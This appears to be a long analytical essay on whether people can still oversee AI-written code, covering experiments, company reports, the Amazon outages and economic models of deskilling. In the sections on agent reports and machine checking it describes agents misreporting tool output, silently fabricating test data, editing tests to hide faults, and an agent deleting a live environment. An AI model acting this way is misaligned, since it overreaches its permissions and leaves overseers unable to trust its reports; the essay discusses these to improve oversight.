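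Memory probably accounts for part of the gap. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% of those in their AI-assisted code. Remembering the original helps when someone has altered code that used to be correct. An AI's own mistake is there from the start, so there is no correct version to remember, and the advantage of having written the code could be smaller.

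Skill mattered more than who had written the code. Each extra point on a five-point scale of self-rated coding ability was associated with taking 37% less time to find a fault, while writing the code by hand instead of using AI cut that time by 22%. If this holds more widely, good programmers can delegate a task and still check the result fairly well, but beginners who delegate may never become skilled enough to do the same.

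The AI also saved about ten minutes of programming per task, while checking the resulting code took only half a minute longer. Participants could have spent two or three of the saved minutes studying the code and still finished much sooner than without the AI. In screen recordings, they ran about as many checks on the AI-assisted code as on their own, which suggests that they didn't use the time this way. Ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self".

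### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. With GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, the students worked twice as fast and their code passed more tests. They scored 48% on questions about the application, compared with 52% without Copilot, a difference well within chance. But they always used Copilot second, after half an hour with the same application, and this familiarity could have hidden a loss of understanding. Students who understood the code better were nearly five times as likely to look at it again after making a change, although they may have done so because they were better programmers.

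Experiments on learning more generally have found both gains and losses. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which those who had been able to use an AI assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI. Most of the gain lasted a week. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The gain was concentrated among people who asked for explanations of concepts, and the harm among those who asked for solutions. People again chose how to use the AI, but the direction matches the pattern Shen and Tamkin saw.

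Using AI to write code may not make it harder for other programmers to develop later. In an experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional programmers, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025, *Echoes of AI*) had some participants add a feature to a web application with or without AI, then had others develop the results further without AI. The second group took about as long and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier programmer had used AI. That is reassuring for a company that expects to hand its code to someone new. But the experiment didn't measure how well the original programmers understood their work, and it took place in late 2024, before agents wrote much of the code.

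### An hour is not a career

Shen and Tamkin measured what people learned about one library in about an hour. The writer Tom Smykowski, quoted by the software news site InfoQ (2026), objected that this shows how AI affects learning unfamiliar things, not how it affects programmers in general. He is right, but programmers have to learn unfamiliar things throughout their careers. In the experiment, AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience, so experience did not seem to protect people when the material was new.

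A programmer might also catch up later, when a fault forces them to study the library, but there is little evidence on this. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) had 55 undergraduates complete three short programs and quizzed them on the content. Those who used ChatGPT wrote better programs but recalled less of the content, both immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%). Two days is still a short time in which to catch up.

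The effect looks less alarming over whole courses. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students, three of which lasted more than ten weeks. On average, students with AI did slightly better in exams, by 0.14 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Gains appeared only where students could still use AI in the exam, so the average probably overstates their unaided skill.

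*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks beyond single courses and finds that newer cohorts of learners practise differently from earlier ones. The change is consistent with AI use, but the paper can't establish that AI caused it. Nobody has randomly assigned working programmers to use or avoid AI for several years and then tested how well they find faults, so the size of any effect over a career is unknown.

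### What a supervisor of agents has to know

One student in Balepur's study asked what "the point of learning all this" was if AI could build the website. Most programmers don't read the machine code their compilers produce, and they may eventually stop reading most of the code an agent writes. Better agents would make that safer. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect that remembering a function's exact syntax will matter less.

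The comparison with compilers is limited, because a compiler translates exact instructions whose meaning the programming language defines, while an agent starts from an ordinary request and has to guess what it leaves unsaid, which is usually a lot. Suppose an agent makes an app retry a payment whenever the bank's reply doesn't arrive. The tests pass because they cover only payments that failed. But sometimes the bank takes the money and only the reply gets lost, so the app charges the customer twice. A supervisor can spot this without reading the code, but has to know that a missing reply doesn't always mean a failed payment.

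Supervisors therefore need to understand what the system should do in unusual cases, how its parts depend on each other, and which test would reveal a mistake. AI users seem to miss some of this knowledge. RDEL's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* summarises an experiment in which AI users had significantly more trouble explaining why they had written their code a certain way, but not significantly more trouble finding where it did something. An agent can find the right line for a supervisor in seconds. It can also offer a reason for its design, but the supervisor has to judge whether that reason is good.

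Somebody also has to take over when the agent can't fix its own mistake. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt that they could repair a live system faster if they knew its code deeply. Six participants in Oertel's study described pasting an error message into the chatbot, getting new code that also failed, and repeating the process without understanding the problem any better. More capable agents will get stuck less often, but the faults they can't fix will tend to be harder, and the person who takes over will have to work out the cause from the evidence. Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind in this kind of debugging.

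## Who can correct the code when AI writes most of it?

The programmers in these experiments used AI for about an hour on small exercises. At some companies, AI now writes most of the code that customers depend on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still have to approve the AI-generated code.

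Some teams have stopped writing code altogether. Katelyn Lesse, who leads platform engineering at Anthropic, said in October that Claude writes all of the team's code (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码*). Leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar claims in reporting from January (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Most firms are well behind. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* gives that figure as the average across more than 500 organisations in early 2026, based on developers' own estimates.

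Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the percentage of code written by AI is a poor measure of automation. It depends on whether a company counts throwaway scripts, and nobody knows how to convert it into engineers' time saved. The percentage is more informative about oversight, because people who want to understand code they didn't write have to read or test it.

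Agents also work for longer without help. METR, a research nonprofit, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic's report cites METR's estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, and that the later Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

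### Anthropic's engineers on their own work

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, and others that it needed only a light check.

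Engineers preferred to delegate tasks whose results they could check quickly, boring tasks, and code that didn't have to be good. The transcripts show that they were also stepping in less. Between February and August, Claude's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

Some engineers worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Supervising Claude takes coding skills, which people may lose by relying on Claude. One engineer explained that debugging a hard problem by hand involves reading a lot of code unrelated to the solution, but this reading builds up a picture of how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only an experienced person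 would have recognised as a problem.

Others were less concerned. One admitted to losing skills but expected to regain them if needed, and another doubted that programming would return to the way it was. These views are good reasons not to mourn typing code by hand, but they don't help someone who has to judge a dangerous proposal today.

The answers were not anonymous. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so they may have had stronger views than their colleagues. The study recorded what engineers feared but did not test whether they were missing more of Claude's mistakes.

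A year later, time had become a problem as well as skill. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many turned to "meta-work", the study's term for work that includes monitoring agents and building tools to make the agents' activity visible. This is informating in Zuboff's sense, and employees were doing it for themselves because they could no longer keep up by reading.

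In a separate analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Either kind of decision can cause serious faults. In the payment app that charged customers twice, the decision to retry whenever the bank's reply didn't arrive would probably have counted as one about how to do it.

### Two failures at Amazon

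Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a single week in early 2026. In one of them, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user's error and systems that let the error spread too far. It did not identify this incident as the six-hour outage, which it had blamed on a faulty software deployment.

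This is only partly convincing. Better safeguards would have contained the mistake, and an engineer might have been misled by the old wiki without any AI, but the AI's wrong advice was still one of the causes. The case also counts against assuming that informating is safe, because the AI supplied information and a person made the decision. The engineer apparently did not realise the information was out of date. A tool that showed the original wiki page and the date of its last edit would have made that easier to notice.

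Amazon did not explain who noticed the fault, who worked out the cause or how long it took. Someone traced it to the wiki, so at least that part of the oversight worked.

Accounts of what changed afterwards conflict. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false, and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers did not need senior sign-off. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, and the Financial Times' report that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon confirms only that it fixed the problem and updated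 its internal guidance.

A sign-off rule might not have prevented the wiki incident. If the rule applied only to code that an AI had written or edited, it would not have covered a change that an engineer made by hand after asking an AI for advice.

An earlier incident at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, is a clearer example of automating. In December 2025, engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times, and a service that customers use to track their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon again blamed user error, because an engineer's role had the wrong access permissions, and argued any tool could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

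AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack notes that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A reviewer who understands the system could well stop a dangerous change, but tighter permissions are a more dependable safeguard against this particular failure, because an agent without permission to delete a live system can't delete it even if a tired reviewer approves the change.

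### More code for people to review

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) analysed records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents increased the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit for review) by 23%.

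Finished work did not increase detectably, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute this to code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

The additional revision requests are partly reassuring, because they mean reviewers are still finding problems. They also suggest that there were more problems to find, or that the code was harder to follow. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, wrote of an earlier version of the study that code quality did not seem to be suffering. If so, reviewers may have been keeping quality up by spending more time on each change.

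Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

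| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The number of lines of code grew to 17.3 times its old level, while the number of pull requests grew to 2.5 times its old level, so the average pull request probably became about seven times as long. A reviewer would have to spend far more time on each one or read it less closely.

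Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two had equal weight, a stage's output would be

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where everything starts at 1. With the same human effort, ten times as much code would raise output by about 26%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by no more than that.

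A firm could get around this limit by reviewing code less strictly. It would release software faster, so its productivity figures would improve, but more faults would reach customers. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so their data probably wouldn't reveal the extra faults.

Reviewers also have to catch a larger share of faults to keep the number they miss constant. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though the company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. If reviewers used to catch 80% of faults and the number of faults per line has not changed, they would now have to catch 97.5% to miss no more than before. Code with an eighth as many faults per line would also keep the number constant, but many of Anthropic's staff judged in mid-2026 that Claude's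 code was only about as good as human code.

People seem to review code less deeply when they work with agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. In Anthropic's June report, one of its employees described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

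### What agents leave out of their reports

A developer who doesn't have time to read the code may rely on the agent's summary of its work, which can be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes agents that misrepresent what a software tool returned or invent a tool that doesn't exist, and cites a finding that efforts to improve agents' reasoning make such errors worse. A summary can also leave something out, which can be even harder to notice than a false statement.

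Suppose a developer asks an agent to test an app's payment records against a file from the bank. The agent can't find the file, so it makes up sample data and runs the tests on that. It then reports, truthfully, that all the tests passed. The developer could check a false statement, but has no particular reason to suspect that the file was missing when the agent doesn't mention it.

A firm could instruct its agents to report anything that blocked their work, but an agent might not always comply. A more dependable safeguard would be to have ordinary software record every file the agent tried and failed to open, and attach the list to the agent's report. The developer would then know about the missing file whether or not the agent mentioned it.

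### Can machines do the checking?

People may not need to read all the code that AI writes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, and that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, far more than a human reviewer would have the patience for.

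Automated review can find faults that skilled people miss. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website and estimated that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. AI can also help diagnose faults. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and very little explanation. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days.

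Before AI, no one person understood all of a large company's software, but each part usually had somebody who knew it well. If a firm leaves both the writing and the reviewing to AI, there may be parts that nobody understands.

AI review is also not yet good enough to make up for a large increase in code. If human reviewers catch 80% of faults and an AI catches a third of the rest, together they catch about 87%, well short of the 97.5% in the earlier example. Anthropic's estimate comes from mistakes its human engineers had missed, and Claude might be worse at finding faults in code written by another copy of Claude, because both may misunderstand a request in the same way.

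Tests avoid some of these problems if someone designs them well. Lesse described how Anthropic's platform team moved a large codebase from Python to Rust. The engineers designed a way to verify the result and left most of the remaining work to agents. Translating code between programming languages suits this approach particularly well, because the old program can supply the expected answer for any input. A new feature has no old program to check against, so someone has to decide what the right answers are.

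Lesse also said that agents at Anthropic now repair tests without human involvement. This saves work when a test is out of date. But a test may fail because the code is wrong, and an agent that changes the test to make it pass will hide the fault.

### What a proof leaves to people

Formal proof is the strongest case for replacing human reading of code. A proof can show that a program meets a requirement on every possible input, while a test tries only some of them. Mathematicians use the same method to check theorems.

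A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the length of the proof matters much less. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read a proof of 17 million lines.

If a proof were written in Lean, nobody would have to read it to know that it was correct. People would still have to trust Lean's checking program and the basic assumptions of the mathematics, and confirm that the proof established the statement they intended.

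The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½. If someone mistakenly asked Lean to check a statement about only those zeros whose real part is greater than 1, Lean would accept a proof of it, because there are no such zeros and any claim about all of them is automatically true. Lean can't detect that the person meant to ask about something else, but a mathematician could spot the mistake, because the statement and its definitions are short and experts agree on what they should be.

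Most software has no statement like that. Even a simple requirement is easy to get wrong. If the only requirement for a sorting program is that it always return a list in order, a program that returns an empty list every time meets it. The specification must also require the program to keep every item it received.

A payment app is much harder to specify. Its correct behaviour depends on how the bank's computers behave, what the law requires and what customers expect, and any of these can change after someone has written the specification. People may not even agree on what the app should do when a payment is late or a customer disputes it. Similarly, in Amazon's wiki incident, the wiki's instructions would still have been out of date even if an AI had proved that a change matched them.

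Firms can still benefit from machine checking without a complete specification. They can state a few important rules exactly, for example that a transfer between two accounts must not change their combined balance, or that an agent must never delete a live database. Software can then enforce these rules or prove that the code follows them, and people can spend their limited time on behaviour that is harder to define. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, checking many more rules this way should become practical.

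Somebody still has to notice which rules are missing. An agent could prove that the payment app retries whenever the bank's reply is lost, but if no rule forbids double charges, the app would still charge some customers twice.

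## Why do firms automate work whose expertise they still need?

Many executives know that automation can erode their firms' skills. In a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders already saw deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. But a firm can have a sensible reason to automate each task and still end up without the people it needs to correct its AI.

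### Saving now and paying later

Singh and colleagues model a firm's choice over two periods. The AI does the job better than the worker when it functions, but it sometimes fails and leaves the worker to do the job alone. The firm decides how much of the work should involve the worker. Suppose the AI gets 90% of tasks right and the worker alone gets 60% right. If fully involving the worker brings accuracy halfway down to the worker's own level, it cuts the share of correct tasks from 90% to 75%. A manager who considered only the current period would therefore leave everything to the AI.

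In the basic model, the firm accepts that loss only because a practised worker will be more useful when the AI fails later. A more reliable AI weakens this reason. It also makes skill harder to maintain, because the worker has fewer failures to practise on. To keep a worker's skill constant, the firm must involve them in a share of the work equal to

γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast skill fades and φ is how fast the worker learns. With γ at 0.3 and φ at 0.5, values the paper uses in its own examples, the worker has to take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time. If it fails only 5% of the time, the figure is 92%. As the AI improves, the firm therefore has less reason to pay for practice, just when it would have to pay for more.

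This result depends on the formula's assumption that workers need both a functioning AI to learn from and some failures to handle alone. If they learned only by working with a functioning AI, the required share would stay the same however reliable the AI became.

Singh and colleagues describe a model by Bastani and Cachon in which motivating people to watch for errors becomes prohibitively costly as the errors become rarer. Suppose a firm pays reviewers a bonus for each error they find, and they look carefully only if they can expect to earn £2 per case. A £20 bonus is enough if one case in ten contains an error, but the bonus has to be £2,000 if only one in a thousand does.

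The savings from automation appear in the next set of accounts, but the loss of skilled reviewers doesn't. By the time the firm needs those reviewers, the manager who approved the change may have left.

### Which expertise does the firm still need?

The answer depends partly on whose work the AI takes over. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm whose problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1. Junior workers solve problems up to their own level of knowledge and ask experts about the rest. Juniors who know more are paid more but take up less of the experts' time, so the firm hires juniors with whatever level of knowledge minimizes its total wage bill. The AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and the firm has a person check everything the AI does.

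If the AI takes over the juniors' easier tasks, the firm needs fewer juniors, but they have to know enough to check the AI's work. With fewer juniors, the firm can afford to pay for more knowledge per person. If the AI instead answers questions that juniors would have taken to an expert, the firm can hire juniors who know less, and the experts check the work that juniors do with the AI's guidance.

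A small example shows the difference. Let basic pay be 0.25 and the premium for knowledge 0.8, and let a consultation take an expert 0.8 of the time a junior needs for a task. Without AI, the best level for a junior is then 0.65. Now suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking an answer takes half as long as doing the task, and correcting a wrong one takes 0.8 as long. If the AI does the easiest 40% of the juniors' tasks, each task needs on average

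0.6 + 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.832

units of junior time. The best level rises to 0.65 / 0.832, or about 0.78. The last column of the table uses the same costs for an AI that gives advice on problems up to a difficulty of 0.7.

| For every 100 problems | No AI | AI does juniors' easier tasks | AI gives the expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problem a junior can solve alone | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
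| Juniors needed | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Experts needed | 28 | 18 | 37 |

In this example, the firm needs more experts after it automates expert advice, because the less knowledgeable juniors produce a great deal of AI-guided work for experts to check. A firm that cut its senior staff as soon as it bought the tool would have too few experts to use it safely.

The model explains well why a firm might still need expertise after automating, but not where that expertise comes from. In the model, a firm can hire a junior at any level of knowledge for a known wage, and nobody learns on the job. The model also assumes that checking removes every error, which the experiments with doctors and programmers make hard to believe. A firm could apply the model by hiring only juniors who can already check an AI's work, but if every firm did so, none would train beginners to that standard.

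### Who pays to train a beginner?

The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that firms have little reason to pay for skills a worker can take elsewhere. If one bank spends years training an analyst, another can hire the analyst away without paying for the training.

Beginners traditionally covered the cost of their training by doing useful work while they learned. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes a law firm that bills a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The firm recovers the cost of training before the lawyer can leave, and the lawyer accepts lower pay in return for learning the job. An AI that reviews contracts in minutes takes away the work that paid for the training. Garicano's co-author, Luis Rayo, says that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing" in Kellogg Insight's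 *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo work out when apprenticeship survives AI. They assume that apprentices can't pay for training up front or credibly promise to pay later, so experts teach them gradually in exchange for work. AI makes the simplest work worthless, but it can also make experts more productive. Training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if an expert produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI.

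Suppose a novice who can barely outperform the AI produces $100 of work an hour, and a fully trained lawyer using AI produces $300. The ratio of expert to novice output is 3, so the apprenticeship is safe. If the AI improves until a novice has to produce $150 an hour to beat it, while the expert stays at $300, the ratio falls to 2. The apprenticeship may still survive, but the senior lawyer has less knowledge left to sell, so the training gets shorter. Further advances could end it.

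Competition for workers can also give firms a reason to train. In the second part of their model, Singh and colleagues let workers choose between two firms that pay the same wage, so a firm can attract them by offering jobs that build skill. The firms tend to offer these jobs to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill is worth more to these workers. Without a rival, a firm would put most effort into its weakest workers. If the model is right, competition may keep good mid-career staff practising their skills but do little for beginners.

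### Learning from a weaker teacher

Training can get worse even if every beginner still finds a job. In Ide (2025), *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, novices learn by working beside an expert and later become experts with the same skill as their mentor. Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future earnings. The best experts therefore don't receive the full value of what they teach. When machines can do more of the routine work, these experts hire fewer novices. The novices they don't hire go to weaker mentors, learn less, and later have less to teach.

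In Ide's numerical example, automation reduces the number of novices per working expert from 1.7 to 1.2, and machines do the newly automated tasks twice as well as novices. After *t* periods, output relative to an economy without the change is

1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84ᵗ

The factor of 1.41 is the gain from the machines' better work. The factor of 1.19 is the gain from experts who previously couldn't get novices and can now run their own teams. The factor of 0.84 reflects the loss in each later period because fewer people learn from the best. Output is 68% higher at first and still 19% higher after two periods, but after three it is slightly lower than it would have been without the automation. Ide's discounting suggests that a period lasts about ten years, so the economy would seem better off for almost three decades.

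The dates aren't a forecast, because few novices inherit exactly their mentor's skill. But Ide cites some evidence that novices learn from the people they work beside. In Emanuel and colleagues' study of a Fortune 500 company, young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. The effect could also reverse if automation lets the best experts run so many extra projects that they take on more novices than before.

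*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) explains why a single firm is unlikely to correct the problem. In the model, people learn from the tasks that machines don't do, then become managers who use the same technology to create new tasks. Each firm is too small to affect how much workers across the industry learn, so it ignores their learning when it decides what to automate.

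When learning on the job matters enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, firms automate little, workers learn a lot, and cheaper technology helps skilled managers create more tasks. In the other, firms automate heavily, workers learn little, and cheaper technology can push learning towards zero. Total output and workers' lifetime welfare are lower in the second state, but firms' profits are about the same in both. Workers bear almost all of the loss, so a firm that looked only at its profits would have little reason to notice it.

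### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Several studies suggest that firms are employing fewer junior workers because of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers did not. Xu and colleagues report this decline as about 13% and Ide reports it as 16%, apparently because they cite different versions of the study. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by about 9% relative to other firms, mostly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing them.

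Other explanations fit some of the same data. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) points out that jobs exposed to AI can often be done from home, and that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens when researchers account for this. One study attributes weak junior hiring in Germany more to the recession than to AI. Another, covering 110 economies, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

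To find out how managers make the choice, Rost and Stephany ran an experiment within a survey of 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. They asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Half read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data or doing simple research, and half read about tasks that required judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. Both descriptions presented the work as suitable for an entry-level employee.

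Managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone when the work required judgement, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They also considered human review of the AI's output more important for this work, though they already rated its importance at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised tasks. But newcomers have usually learned to do complex work by first doing the simple work that managers are more willing to automate.

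Before reading the scenario, most managers said they expected that AI would not change their own hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hires | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hires | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to work with the AI, but managers expected to hire fewer of them too. Managers of firms with falling revenue were the most likely to expect cuts, and some may be attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway. The final sample is only about an eighth of the firms the survey contacted, and managers may act differently with a real budget than they say they would in an imagined case.

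None of these figures measures how many beginners still get to practise the judgement they will later need. An entry-level job spent passing questions to a chatbot counts the same as one spent learning from an expert.

### Managers, benchmarks and vendors

Some managers may automate to protect their own authority, like the pulp-mill managers who restricted what operators could do with cost data. There is little direct evidence that this motive affects AI purchases, and the German managers at least said they valued human review.

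How developers measure progress probably matters more. METR, for example, estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete alone. A developer can raise that score by making the AI better at finishing work without help, but the score doesn't rise if the AI leaves its user better informed.

Vendors have a similar incentive. If an AI can replace a worker who earns £50,000 a year, the vendor can use that salary to justify the price. An AI that helps an operator notice faults earlier may be worth just as much, but the customer can't see the benefit until there is a fault, and may not recognise it even then.

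Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that this preoccupation with matching people is a mistake. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thought that technologists, executives and policymakers had too much incentive to build machines that imitate people. The trap is that workers whom such machines can replace lose bargaining power, and with it much of their ability to demand a different kind of technology. He pointed out that if an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and tunics but no vaccines. Most of the later rise in living standards came from things people could not do before.

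### Should governments steer AI towards workers?

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) that the US government tax labour no more heavily than equipment and software, and fund research on AI that complements workers. They also proposed a centre of expertise within government that could advise on whether a tool sold as helpful to teachers or nurses really was.

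Afrouzi and colleagues warn against taxing AI as a whole, because doing so would also discourage managers from using AI to create new work. Based on their model, they favour taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidising spending on new tasks at the same rate. This would be hard to administer. A programmer can use one subscription both to have code written and to have it explained, and a tax office could hardly tell which use had earned the profit.

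There is also a good case for letting firms automate as they choose. Automation lowers prices, and people who can't afford a lawyer might gain a great deal from cheap contract review. In Swedish breast screening, using AI cut radiologists' reading by 44% and helped catch more cancers. Some skills also aren't worth preserving. A reader commenting on the Silicon Continent essay gives the example of using a card catalogue to find library books.

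Automation can increase the value of expertise. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, explain that when machines take over an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise and pays better, though fewer people can do it. Automating the expert tasks instead allows more people to qualify for the job and tends to lower wages. A government that wanted to help workers would therefore have to choose between the people already in an occupation and those trying to enter it.

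Planners could also misjudge the future. In Ide's example, if society discounts the future by 4% a year, the slower growth in skill outweighs the early gains and automation leaves people worse off. At 5%, automation is worthwhile if we ignore the cost of the machines. No government knows its economy well enough to rely on a difference that small. A government would also need to know whether the best experts would take on fewer novices or more.

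These objections are strong where failures do little damage and are easy to notice, but weaker where an error would harm customers and nobody at the firm could recognise it, because lower prices don't compensate a patient whose tumour the software missed.

However, steering firms towards augmentation would not necessarily preserve oversight. In the model by Xu and colleagues, when an AI assistant helps juniors with problems beyond their own knowledge, the firm hires juniors who know less. This opens the job to more people, which is one aim of pro-worker AI, but these juniors can't check the hardest work they produce, so the firm still needs experts to check it.

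## Can training, practice and legal duties keep people able to oversee AI?

A firm that automates work but wants to keep its expertise has to pay for the practice that the work used to provide, and many firms have reasons to delay doing so. Airlines have been trying to solve this problem for decades, because their pilots usually fly by hand only around take-off and landing but must be able to take over at any moment.

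### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

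Casner and colleagues tested whether automation has a similar effect on people who fly all the time. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised flying with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. When the pilots had to fly this way, they strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases on arrival, compared with 1 of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that could be due to chance.

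The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the older radio equipment, but the pilots lost track of where they were and what came next. Only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six didn't fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

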